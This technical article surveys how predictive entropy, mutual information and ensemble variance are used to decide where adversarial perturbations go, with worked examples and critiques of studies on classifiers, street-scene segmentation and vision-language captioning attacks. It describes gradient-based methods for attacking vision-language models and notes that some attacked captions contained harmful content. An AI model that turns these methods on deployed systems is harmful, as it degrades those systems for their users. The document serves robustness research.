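# Predictive Entropy as a Guide to Where an Input Should Be Attacked

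## What predictive entropy measures and what "where to attack" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still sees what was there before. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) slightly changed the pixels of a photograph of an umbrella that an image classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then labelled it a slug with over 99% certainty.

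Anyone who makes an adversarial example has to decide where to change the input. Many attacks change every pixel. Others first find the places where the model is uncertain, on the theory that an uncertain prediction is easier to change than a confident one. They usually measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs. Whether this is sensible depends on what the entropy measures and on what "where" means, since researchers use the word for several different choices.

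### How an attack works

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a model already in use. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much. For example, NIST mentions a commercial detector of phishing pages whose attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred their images. Evaluators still assume the attacker has full knowledge because they want to test the model against the worst case.

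An attack also needs a limit, called the perturbation budget, because otherwise the attacker could replace the picture of the umbrella with one of a slug. The most common kind of budget sets a maximum amount, epsilon, by which any pixel may change. A common value is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Other budgets limit how many pixels may change.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It repeats one step:

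$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the true label less probability (typically, it is minus the logarithm of that probability). The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back within it.

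An attacker doesn't have to confine the attack to part of the image, but evaluators have reasons to want this. Göpfert and colleagues point out that an evenly spread attack leaves patterns in smooth areas, where people notice them. Sometimes the attacker can only reach part of the scene, as with the stickers on road signs and the printed spectacle frames that NIST lists among physical attacks. Attacking one part can also show how much the model depends on it. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a simple test of this, in which the attacker takes a single gradient step inside one region, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and measures how much the loss changes.

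Restricting an attack can increase the number of iterations it needs. Göpfert and colleagues scaled the changes with a random pattern, whose average strength they set to 43%, 14% and 4% of an attack at full strength everywhere. All three versions still made the classifier label the image a slug with over 99% certainty, but they took 14, 17 and 86 iterations respectively. With more iterations, the attacked pixels change more, so a smaller area does not by itself make an attack harder to see.

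### The entropy of a prediction

A classifier returns more than a label. For each input it gives every possible label a probability, and this list is its predictive distribution. (For an ensemble of several networks, or one network that runs several times with random variation, the predictive distribution is the average of the lists.) The predictive entropy condenses the list into one number:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

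With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a classifier of handwritten digits, which has ten classes:

- If it gives one digit a probability of 1 and the others 0, the entropy is 0.
- If it splits its probability evenly between 1 and 7, the entropy is the logarithm of 2, or 0.693 nats.
- If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, the entropy is the logarithm of 10, or 2.303 nats, the largest value that ten classes allow.

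Entropy measures the spread over all the classes, so it can be high even when the top class is well ahead of the second. If the classifier gives one digit 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the other nine, the entropy is 1.27 nats, nearly twice that of the even split between 1 and 7. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. The umbrella classifier was 99% certain of the wrong label, "slug", so its entropy was at most about 0.125 nats, compared with a maximum of 6.9 for 1,000 labels.

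High entropy can have two causes, which Smith and Gal (2018) distinguish in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Their example is a coin flip, where the best possible prediction is half and half, and more flips will not improve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the model's parameters well. A digit classifier would have this kind of uncertainty about sevens with a bar through the stem if its training set held hardly any of them. Many parameter settings would fit the training set equally well but disagree about a barred seven, and a few hundred more examples would resolve the disagreement.

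Predictive entropy does not distinguish ambiguity in the input (aleatoric uncertainty) from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 may produce 0.693 nats, and so may a clear barred 7 that the model has not learned to recognize. For this reason, Smith and Gal call the entropy "not an entirely satisfactory measure" and prefer mutual information, which isolates the epistemic part.

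### One number, not a map

The entropy formula sums over labels, not pixels. The classifier returns one predictive distribution, and therefore one entropy, for all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If the entropy for a photograph of an umbrella is 0.4 nats, the definition does not determine how much of that is due to the handle.

An attacker who wants a map of the input has to do more than compute its entropy. He can cover each part of the image in turn and recompute the entropy, take the gradient of the entropy with respect to each pixel, or train a second network to propose a mask, as *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021) does. Each method gives a value for every part of the image. But the value describes how the prediction responds to a particular change in that part, and a different change, such as painting it grey instead of blurring it, may well give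 a different map.

Some models produce many entropies for one input. A segmentation model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, compute an entropy for each of those labels. These entropies form a grid of the same shape as the photograph, but they describe the model's outputs. A high value means that the label at that point is uncertain, and the pixels responsible may lie elsewhere, so the grid doesn't necessarily show where to attack the input. For example, patch attacks, which Maag and Fischer discuss for comparison, alter one small rectangle and aim to cause errors across the whole image.

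Language models yield an entropy at every position in the prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this sequence of values to look for attacks hidden in a user's message. Each value measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the text so far, not how much the token at that position influences the model's answer. For example, the entropy after "the" may be high even when "the" has no effect on the answer.

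### Three choices that go by the name of "where"

An attacker chooses which elements of the input to change, which outputs to target if the model has many, and in which direction to move the input. The attacker can use entropy to make any one of these choices without using it for the others.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, describe an attack whose notation keeps the choices apart. Their targets are vision-language models, which take an image along with a text prompt and answer in words, and their aim is to make the answers incoherent or confidently wrong. They alter an image $x$ as follows:

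$$x_\delta = \Pi(x + M \odot \delta)$$

The change is $\delta$, and the projection keeps the pixels in their valid range. The mask $M$ is a pattern of ones and zeros that sets which input elements, here pixels, can be changed. The target output is the next token at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The direction is whatever raises the entropy of that token, averaged over several models. In one version, the mask allows changes only within a square of 224 by 224 pixels, about 9% of a screenshot of a web page. The researchers fixed this square at the centre and did not use entropy to place it.

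*Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also uses entropy to choose outputs. A vision-language model writes a caption one token at a time, with a predictive distribution for each token. The attack has the model caption the untouched image, selects the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, and then looks for a change to the image that raises the entropy at those positions further. The change may fall on any pixel, within a budget of 8/255, so entropy determines which caption positions to attack but not which parts of the image to alter.

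In Maag and Fischer's attack, entropy determines how much each output counts, but not the direction of the attack. They keep the ordinary loss and multiply each pixel's share of it by $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for that pixel. A pixel whose prediction is split evenly between two classes therefore gets twice the weight of one whose prediction is certain. In most of their experiments the perturbation covers the whole image, and when they restrict it to a subset of pixels, they choose the subset at random. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing* does choose input regions, but it uses attention, the weight that the model gives to parts of the image when it relates them to the text. On the model Qwen3-VL-8B, regions with more attention tended to show a larger change in the loss after the single-step test. This result supports using attention to choose where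 to attack the input, but it has no bearing on entropy.

An attack can raise the loss while lowering the entropy, so the choice of direction needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose the digit classifier gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.991 and each of the others, including the true one, 0.001. The loss is then 6.9 and the entropy 0.07 nats. Entropy is greatest when every digit has probability 0.1, but the loss there is only 2.303. An attack that starts from a confident correct prediction and keeps raising the loss will typically pass through high entropy and end at a confident wrong prediction. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that, across three datasets, adversarial examples with a higher loss often had a lower entropy. The reason, given by Smith and Gal, is that the probabilities add up to one, so an attack that raises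 the probability of one wrong class must take it from the rest.

### Two kinds of region, two kinds of entropy

"Region" is also ambiguous. It can mean a patch of one image, such as the handle of the umbrella, or an area in the space of all possible inputs. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a single point in a 784-dimensional space. When Smith and Gal write of a region "where the model is poorly constrained", they mean a part of that space about which the training data provide little information. Because each point in the space represents a whole image, a patch such as the upper left corner cannot lie in that region on its own.

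Dia and colleagues conflate the two senses. They define a region as a set of points in an input, such as a patch, scattered pixels or some words of a sentence, but then colour a patch of a panda photograph as the region where the classifier "is poorly constrained". The two senses may be linked, since changing a patch moves the image through the space of inputs, though only along that patch's coordinates. Changing some patches may bring the image towards a poorly constrained part of that space sooner than changing others. High predictive entropy does not show this, so an experimenter would have to. Smith and Gal mention meaningless images that lie far from all training data and still receive confident, low-entropy predictions.

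"Entropy" can also refer to a property of the image itself, which doesn't depend on any model. Göpfert and colleagues' Entropy-based Iterative Method uses this image entropy rather than the classifier's uncertainty. For each pixel, they sort the grey values of the surrounding pixels into bins, treat the share in each bin as a probability, and apply the same formula as before. The result is near zero for a clear sky and high for tall grass. A photograph of a dog in tall grass can have high image entropy across half its area even when the classifier is certain it shows a dog and the predictive entropy is therefore zero.

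Göpfert and colleagues use this quantity because people struggle to notice changes in visually busy areas. They turn it into a strength map that sets how far each pixel moves at each step, while the gradient sets the direction. For a user study, they generated two slug-style attacks on each of 80 photographs, one with the evenly spread Basic Iterative Method and one with their entropy-based method, both aiming for 99% certainty. They showed 35 participants each original beside itself and beside either altered version, for five seconds a pair, and asked whether the two pictures were identical. On average, participants called more than half of the entropy-based pairs identical, far more often than the evenly spread ones.

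In the paper's own tests, participants called the entropy-based pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. This contradicts the paper's claim that people do not perceive these images as different from the originals at all. The changes are hidden well but not completely, and the paper itself notes faint artifacts around pronounced edges.

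## The case for entropy: uncertain predictions are the easiest to change

An attacker with limited resources does best to target the places where the model's answer is easiest to change. The case for entropy is that it identifies these places with very little computation. The attacker can compute it for any classifier that returns probabilities, using one forward pass (a run of the network from input to prediction) and no retraining. Measures that isolate the model's lack of knowledge take more computation, because they need several trained networks or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off.

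Entropy is high when several classes have similar probabilities, so a small change in the scores can make a different class the most likely. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s computes a score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities, so that the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. It gives one image a probability of 0.55 of being a 1 and another image 0.99. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.06 nats, and the score gaps are 0.2 and 4.6. A change to the pixels that shifts the gap by 0.5 towards 7 changes the first prediction to 7, while the second remains 1, with a probability of 0.984.

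This example assumes that the attacker can shift both gaps equally. The distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, depends on both the gap and how strongly the scores respond to changes in the pixels. If the second image's scores respond much more strongly, it may be the easier target despite its low entropy. Entropy takes little compute and gives a first guess, but it doesn't account for this response.

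Smith and Gal object that entropy mixes ambiguity in the input with gaps in what the model has learned. This matters less to an attacker than to someone deciding whether to trust the model, because a small perturbation changes an evenly split prediction whether the image is an ambiguous scrawl or a clear barred 7 that the model never learned. The difference does affect whether the changed label counts as an error. People may disagree about the scrawl too, so a new label for it is hardly an error, but calling the barred 7 a 1 is plainly wrong.

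### Weighting the pixels of a street scene

Maag and Fischer applied this argument to segmentation. At the resolution they used, a model labels 524,288 pixels in each street scene, and the attacker wants as many of these labels as possible to be wrong. Because all the labels depend on the same image, a change that pushes one towards an error may push another back towards the right answer. The attacker therefore has to decide which predictions to favour.

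With Maag and Fischer's weights, the loss for the whole image is:

$$L^U = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} e^{U_z} L_z$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pixels, $L_z$ is the ordinary loss at pixel $z$, and $U_z$ measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction at that pixel. When $U_z$ is the entropy, the weight ranges from 1, when the prediction is fully certain, to the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely.

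In a linear classifier, a small margin between the top class and its closest rival would be the natural sign of an easy target. But neural networks are not linear, and a perturbation that has to serve every pixel may push a given pixel towards some class other than its closest rival. Maag and Fischer therefore compared four choices for $U_z$:

- the entropy
- one minus the margin
- one minus the gap between the most likely and the least likely class
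- one minus the average gap between the most likely class and each of the others

Maag and Fischer ran the comparison on DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, using Cityscapes images of street scenes in German towns. Their attacks included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the kind that projected gradient descent repeats, and ALMA prox, a much slower attack designed for segmentation. All four measures gave almost the same results. The plain margin did worst overall, and entropy was slightly ahead for iterative FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step several times. They concluded that it helps to consider more than one rival class and to give more likely rivals more influence. From then on, they measured uncertainty only with entropy.

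This is weak evidence for entropy in particular. The gap-based weights cannot exceed $e$ (about 2.72), while the entropy weight can reach the number of classes, so entropy's small lead may come from stronger weighting rather than a better choice of pixels. When there are many classes, the gap to the least likely class and the average gap are both usually close to the probability of the top class, which explains why their results were almost the same.

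Entropy and the margin can disagree about which pixel is the easier target. A pixel split evenly between two classes gets a weight of 2 from entropy and 2.72 from the margin. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally, the weights are 3.56 and 1.40. The second pixel is therefore the easier target by entropy, and the first is easier by the margin. The attack worked about equally well with either measure, so either such cases are rare in street scenes or the attack is not very sensitive to the weights.

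### Pixels that are already wrong

Maag and Fischer also tested a second scheme. During the attack, it sets the loss to zero for every pixel where the model already gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%, and leaves the loss of all other pixels unchanged. This worked better than entropy weighting on all the networks they tested, both on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC 2012, which contains photographs of people, animals, vehicles and indoor objects. Combining the two schemes did not improve the results further.

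The arithmetic of the loss suggests why. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability $p$, its slope with respect to the true label's score is $p - 1$. The size of this slope, $1 - p$, indicates how hard a pixel pulls on the shared perturbation, other things being equal. For a pixel with only two possible labels, and with the weight held fixed while the attack computes the gradient, the pull is as follows:

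| Probability of the true label | Ordinary loss | Entropy weighting | Dropping confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (confidently right) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 (confidently wrong) | 0.999 | 1.007 | 0 |

The ordinary loss already gives almost no influence to pixels that are confidently right, but it gives the most influence to pixels that are confidently wrong, where the attacker has nothing left to gain. Entropy weighting doubles the influence of an uncertain pixel, which only makes it equal to that of a confidently wrong one. Dropping the confidently wrong pixels from the loss removes their influence entirely.

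The second scheme still takes uncertainty into account. The attack keeps targeting misclassified pixels below the 75% threshold because changes aimed at other pixels could shift them back to the correct label. The scheme also needs the true labels, which evaluators have. An outside attacker might have to use the model's predictions for the untouched image instead.

The new loss helped projected gradient descent most, raising the share of wrong pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points. Without it, the attack did poorly on Cityscapes. It often made the model give every pixel of an image the same wrong label, and when this failed, the model mislabeled only a few pixels. Once Maag and Fischer dropped the confident errors, the attack succeeded on almost all images. The new loss also brought the strongest version of iterative FGSM close to ALMA prox, with about 3 to 5% of the running time.

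Maag and Fischer then compared the second scheme with a more elaborate one from Qu, Li and Wang (2023), whose attack concentrates on pixels with a small certified radius. A pixel's certified radius is the size of perturbation up to which its predicted class provably stays the same. Maag and Fischer replaced the weighting in that attack's code with their own and attacked the network PSPNet on Pascal VOC. When the budget limited the overall size of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm), 86.54% of pixels were misclassified with their scheme and 59.92% with certified-radius weighting. When it limited the largest change to any one element (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the figures were 99.69% and 82.50%. Certified-radius weighting also made the attack take about 1.4 times as long.

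These results show that a theoretically motivated measure of fragility can be a poor way to weight an attack. One possible reason is that the certified radius is only a lower bound, so a small radius may mean that the pixel's label is easy to change or just that the method could not prove a larger one. The results are for dropping confident errors, so they don't show that entropy is a better guide than the certified radius.

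Maag and Fischer also attacked a random subset of the input pixels, as many as a patch attack would cover. The random pixels caused more errors than the patch once each pixel could change by 16 brightness steps on the network DDRNet, or by 32 on the network BiSeNet. The experiment shows that changing scattered pixels can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't test whether pixels chosen by entropy would do more.

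### Uncertain words in a caption

Captions provide another reason to attack uncertain predictions. A vision-language model chooses each token based on those it has already written, so changing one token can redirect the rest of the text. He and colleagues expected this to matter most at high-entropy tokens. Following earlier work on language models, they regard these tokens as forks, such as "and" or "however", where the text could go several ways. They think low-entropy tokens mainly carry knowledge the model has learned well.

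Research on errors that arise without any attack gives the idea some support. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) examined where models that reason about images begin to hallucinate, or assert things the image doesn't support. More than 70% of the tokens that marked a transition in the reasoning had high entropy (at least 1.0), and most hallucinations began at such transitions. The researchers conclude that the high-entropy states trigger the hallucinations, but the finding is a correlation. A difficult step in the reasoning could cause both the uncertainty and the error.

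He and colleagues tested the idea with their attack, which raises the entropy of the most uncertain 20% of caption positions. (The May 2026 version of their paper has a new title, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*.) For captioning, they used 1,000 photographs and three open models.

They measured the damage in two ways. A language model judged whether each new caption was wrong compared with the original one. They also recorded the drop in CIDEr, a score that rises with the number of word sequences a caption shares with reference captions and gives rare sequences more weight. The following results appeared under the paper's original title, with the success rate first and the drop in CIDEr second:

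| Model | Plain projected gradient descent | Top 20% of positions by entropy | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.16%, 0.842 | 94.81%, 0.883 | 94.98%, 0.894 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 88.98%, 0.793 | 93.75%, 0.862 | 94.87%, 0.885 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.75%, 0.834 | 93.12%, 0.846 | 93.70%, 0.853 |

Attacking a fifth of the positions is therefore nearly as effective as attacking them all, but not more effective. He et al. made the same comparison for an older entropy attack, and for questions about images as well as captions. In all twelve comparisons, attacking every position had the higher success rate, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which attacking around 20% of the positions lowered the CIDEr score more than attacking any other share they tried, including all of them.

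The selective attack did not have a smaller perturbation budget either, because the limit on each pixel was the same whether the attack targeted a fifth of the positions or all of them. The May 2026 abstract replaces the original abstract's claim of "substantially smaller budgets" with "fewer decoding positions", which is accurate.

The near-tie may have a simple mathematical cause. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. When their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the slope of the entropy with respect to the gap between their scores has a magnitude of 0.18. When they are 0.999 and 0.001, the magnitude is 0.007, about 26 times smaller. The uncertain positions therefore mostly determine the direction of an attack that tries to raise the entropy everywhere, so leaving out the confident ones changes little.

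He and colleagues also found that the model's preferred token changed much more often at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy than at the remaining 80%. This agrees with the argument that a prediction is easy to change when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. However, an attack that targets only the top 20% would tend to produce such a difference even if high-entropy positions were no easier to change, so the comparison is fair only if the attack targets both groups.

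A better test would be to attack a random 20% of positions. All the tokens depend on the same image, so a perturbation that disrupts how the model processes the image at one position is likely to do so at others. Attacking a random 20% might therefore work nearly as well as attacking the most uncertain 20%. The success of plain projected gradient descent, which reaches about 90% without using entropy, makes this plausible.

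The uncertain positions also change during the attack. In their main experiments, He and colleagues reselected them every 50 steps, based on the caption the model was then producing, and CIDEr dropped by 0.869. When they kept the positions from the untouched photograph throughout, it dropped by only 0.642. Reselecting at every step increased the drop slightly, to 0.878, but took 1,657 seconds instead of 285. Computing entropy once is quick, but on this evidence it is a rather poor guide to the whole attack.

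In another experiment, they chose positions without computing entropy on the model under attack. They listed tokens that an earlier attack had often changed, and targeted any position in the original caption where one of these tokens appeared. This lowered CIDEr by 0.843, compared with 0.807 for positions selected by entropy and 0.860 for the two sets together. The list came from an attack on high-entropy positions, so it is not independent of entropy. But the result suggests that a record of which tokens changed is at least as good a guide as the model's uncertainty.

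Entropy may also be a weak guide to where the image matters. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed the image and measured how much the model's internal representation of each token shifted. The shift was smaller for high-entropy tokens than for tokens that described what was in the image, such as shapes and spatial attributes. Many of the high-entropy tokens were expressions for checking or correcting a line of reasoning, and the paper concluded that entropy mainly reflects uncertainty about language. This is a problem for an attack that can only change pixels, because if the model hesitates between "and" and "while" when either would read well, a different image may not affect its choice. The result comes from chains of reasoning, though, and the mismatch may be smaller in captions, which are largely descriptive.

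He and colleagues found that the uncertain tokens recur across models, which would help an attacker who cannot inspect the target model. The 15 high-entropy tokens that changed most often in Qwen did so in 75 to 96% of cases, and their counterparts in the other two models changed in at least 70%. However, when images altered using one model were tested on another, the CIDEr drop fell to between 0.33 and 0.42. X-Transfer, an attack designed for transfer between models that does not rely on entropy, achieved a drop of 0.73 to 0.81 in the same test. Some of the captions produced under attack contained harmful content, more often when the attack targeted the uncertain positions than when it targeted every position.

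### Leaving the most uncertain tokens alone

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, also alter images to raise the entropy of a model's tokens, but they leave the most uncertain tokens out of the calculation. They want to train the model, not mislead it, which is why their choice looks like the opposite of He and colleagues' advice.

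Yu and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question, such as a geometry problem with a diagram, several times. The training compares each answer's reward with the group average and reinforces the answers that scored above it. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The answers tend to become more alike as training proceeds, so the researchers take one gradient step that changes the diagram slightly to raise the entropy. The model then gives half its answers with the original diagram and half with the altered one.

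A high-entropy token in a successful answer often marks a point where the model had several plausible options and chose one that worked. Yu and colleagues argue that perturbing it would add little variety and might disrupt correct reasoning. In a failed answer, they want to perturb the uncertain tokens, where the model may have made a mistake, and leave out the most certain ones. Their simpler default method excludes both the most and the least uncertain tokens in every answer, which avoids having to sort answers into successes and failures at that stage.

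On a set of geometry problems, with eight answers per question, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 52.47%. Altered images raised this to 53.86% (standard deviation 0.53) when the calculation included every token, and to 54.85% (standard deviation 0.69) when it left out the most uncertain tokens in successful answers. The default method reached 55.02%. These are averages over three runs, and given the standard deviations, chance may explain part of the one-point gain from leaving out uncertain tokens.

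Yu and colleagues protect these tokens for the same reason that an attacker would target them, namely that they seem easy to upset. Their accuracy figures don't test this, however, because they measure how well the model learned and not how easily its tokens changed. Their mathematics also separates being uncertain from being easy to influence. For a small step of size $\epsilon$, the entropy $F$ of an image's selected tokens rises by approximately

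$$\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_I F \rVert_1$$

which is the step size times the sum of the absolute gradients over all the elements of the image $I$. The current entropy does not appear in the formula. Two images with equally uncertain predictions can therefore respond very differently to the same size of step.

Yu and colleagues also tested random noise, a useful comparison for any method based on entropy. At its best strength, the noise gave 53.41% accuracy, compared with 53.86% for the entropy gradient over all tokens. Noise therefore gave about two thirds of the entropy gradient's improvement over ordinary training, although it needed careful tuning and reduced accuracy at its highest strength.

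## The case for mutual information and ensemble disagreement

Entropy can be equally high for the ambiguous scrawl and the unfamiliar barred 7, so Smith and Gal recommend mutual information, which compares the predictions of several versions of the model. If every version gives 1 and 7 similar probabilities, the image is probably ambiguous. If each version is confident but they predict different digits, the training data do not determine the answer.

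### A formula from active learning

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at the formula while working on a different problem. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. Labels are expensive, so the program should choose the input $x$ whose label $y$ would most reduce its uncertainty about the model's parameters $\theta$. Given the training data $D$, the expected reduction is

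$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[\theta \mid D, x, y]$$

The mutual information between an input's label and the model's parameters is the current uncertainty about the parameters minus the average uncertainty that would remain once the label was known. It is hard to compute in this form, because a model may have millions of parameters, and the distribution over them would have to be updated for every candidate input and every possible label.

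Houlsby and colleagues noticed that the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and that mutual information is symmetric. The label provides exactly as much information about the parameters as the parameters provide about the label, so the two can change places:

$$I = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the predictions from the individual versions of the model. Both are entropies over a handful of labels, so they are easy to compute, and the program no longer has to simulate retraining for each candidate.

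The subtraction removes the uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the input. Knowing the right parameters would not help predict a coin flip, so uncertainty about the flip appears in both terms and cancels. The remainder is uncertainty that better knowledge of the parameters would remove. Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it selects inputs on which the plausible versions of the model disagree most.

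The tests of mutual information used Gaussian process classifiers, a type of statistical model, rather than neural networks. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the decision boundary, choosing points by entropy alone worked badly, since no number of labels could make the noisy points predictable. On data without noise the two methods were equivalent, and on many of the real datasets entropy did just as well. The advantage of mutual information therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity. If nearly all the images have clear labels, an attacker gains little by computing it.

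### Four networks and two digits

Suppose that four networks classify an image as a 1 or a 7, and that their joint prediction is the average of their probabilities. The table shows three cases, in nats:

| Probability of a 1 from each network | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
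| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When all four networks give a probability of 0.5, as they might for the scrawl, their average has the same entropy as each network, so the mutual information is zero. When two networks are confident of a 1 and two of a 7, as they might be for the barred 7, the average is still 0.5 but each network's entropy is small, so nearly all the predictive entropy is mutual information.

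When all four networks confidently predict a 1, both measures are low, even if the image is really a 7. Mutual information measures disagreement, so an error that all the networks share does not raise it.

Since the expected entropy can't be negative, mutual information never exceeds the predictive entropy. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that makes the average prediction confident must therefore lower the mutual information too, even where the training data constrain the model poorly. They also note that a single deterministic network always has a mutual information of zero, because the average over one network is that network's own prediction, which makes the predictive and expected entropies equal. An attacker facing an ordinary classifier therefore needs other versions of it to measure disagreement.

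The table also shows a problem with using mutual information to choose targets. Suppose the attacker wants to fool only one of the four networks. In the second case, that network gives its top digit a probability of 0.99, so its score gap is 4.6, while in the first case the gap is zero. If the scores respond equally to changes in the pixels, the ambiguous image in the first case is much easier to flip. High mutual information suggests that the network's prediction is arbitrary and may already be wrong, but not that it is easy to change. This problem doesn't arise if the attacker targets the whole ensemble, because its average probability is 0.5 in both cases.

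### Obtaining several versions of a model

Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation to produce versions of a network. Each run with random units switched off counts as one version. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, Smith and Gal used 20 runs per image, with dropout only in the layers they had retrained. A network that already uses dropout needs no further training, but at 20 runs per step, an attack that recomputes the mutual information at each of 100 gradient steps needs 2,000 runs instead of 100.

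Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, require more computation because they consist of several networks that start from different random parameters and train separately on the same data. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), the computation needed for training usually limits an ensemble to between five and ten members. An ensemble this small will leave out some plausible but less likely parameter settings, which particularly affects the estimate of mutual information.

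*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, which requires random parameters, whereas a trained network's parameters are fixed. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats the ensemble members as samples from the distribution of networks that the same training procedure could have produced. Under this interpretation, mutual information measures how much the prediction depends on the random starting point, which is often a sign of insufficient data but not a direct measure of it.

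*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With four networks and ten digit classes, the limit is 1.386 nats, while the entropy can reach 2.303. Small ensembles also tend to underestimate the disagreement that a very large ensemble would show.

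A simpler measure is how evenly the networks' votes split when each votes for its most probable class. Query by committee, an older active-learning method, selects inputs this way. Houlsby and colleagues criticize it for discarding the networks' confidence. For example, if two networks give the label 1 a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, the vote splits evenly, as it does when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. But the mutual information is 0.0002 nats in the first case and 0.637 in the second. Votes are also of little use to a gradient-based attack, because a small change to a pixel usually changes no votes.

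### Variance as a substitute

Many researchers measure disagreement by softmax variance, which is the variance of the probabilities across the networks. (Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.) Softmax variance approximates mutual information when the networks differ only slightly.

The derivation takes three steps. Let $p_k$ be the probability that one network gives to class $k$, and $\mu_k$ the average of this probability over the networks. Class $k$ contributes $-p_k \log p_k$ to a network's entropy, and the second derivative of this contribution is $-1/p_k$. A Taylor expansion of the entropy around the average prediction therefore gives

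$$H(p) \approx H(\mu) - \sum_k (1 + \log \mu_k)(p_k - \mu_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k - \mu_k)^2}{\mu_k}$$

Averaging over the networks removes the middle term, since deviations from an average cancel out, and turns the squared deviations into variances. Subtracting the result from the predictive entropy $H(\mu)$ leaves

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\mu_k}$$

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) derives this formula and compares it with the one in Smith and Gal's paper. Smith and Gal expanded only the logarithm and obtained the sum of the variances, without the factor of one half or the division by the average probability. The two formulas agree when there are two classes, each with an average probability of 0.5. For example, if two networks assign a class a probability of 0.6 and two assign it 0.4, both formulas give 0.0200, and the exact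 mutual information is 0.0201.

Mutual information and the plain sum of variances diverge when one class is unlikely. Suppose two of four networks give the label 7 a probability of 0.02 and the other two give it 0. The exact mutual information is 0.0070 nats. Toure and Stephens's formula gives 0.0051, but the plain sum of variances gives only 0.0002. Plain variance can't be large for a class whose average probability is near zero, even if the networks disagree about it as much as that average allows. An attacker who ranks images by plain variance will overlook disagreement about unlikely classes, which include many of the wrong labels he might want to produce.

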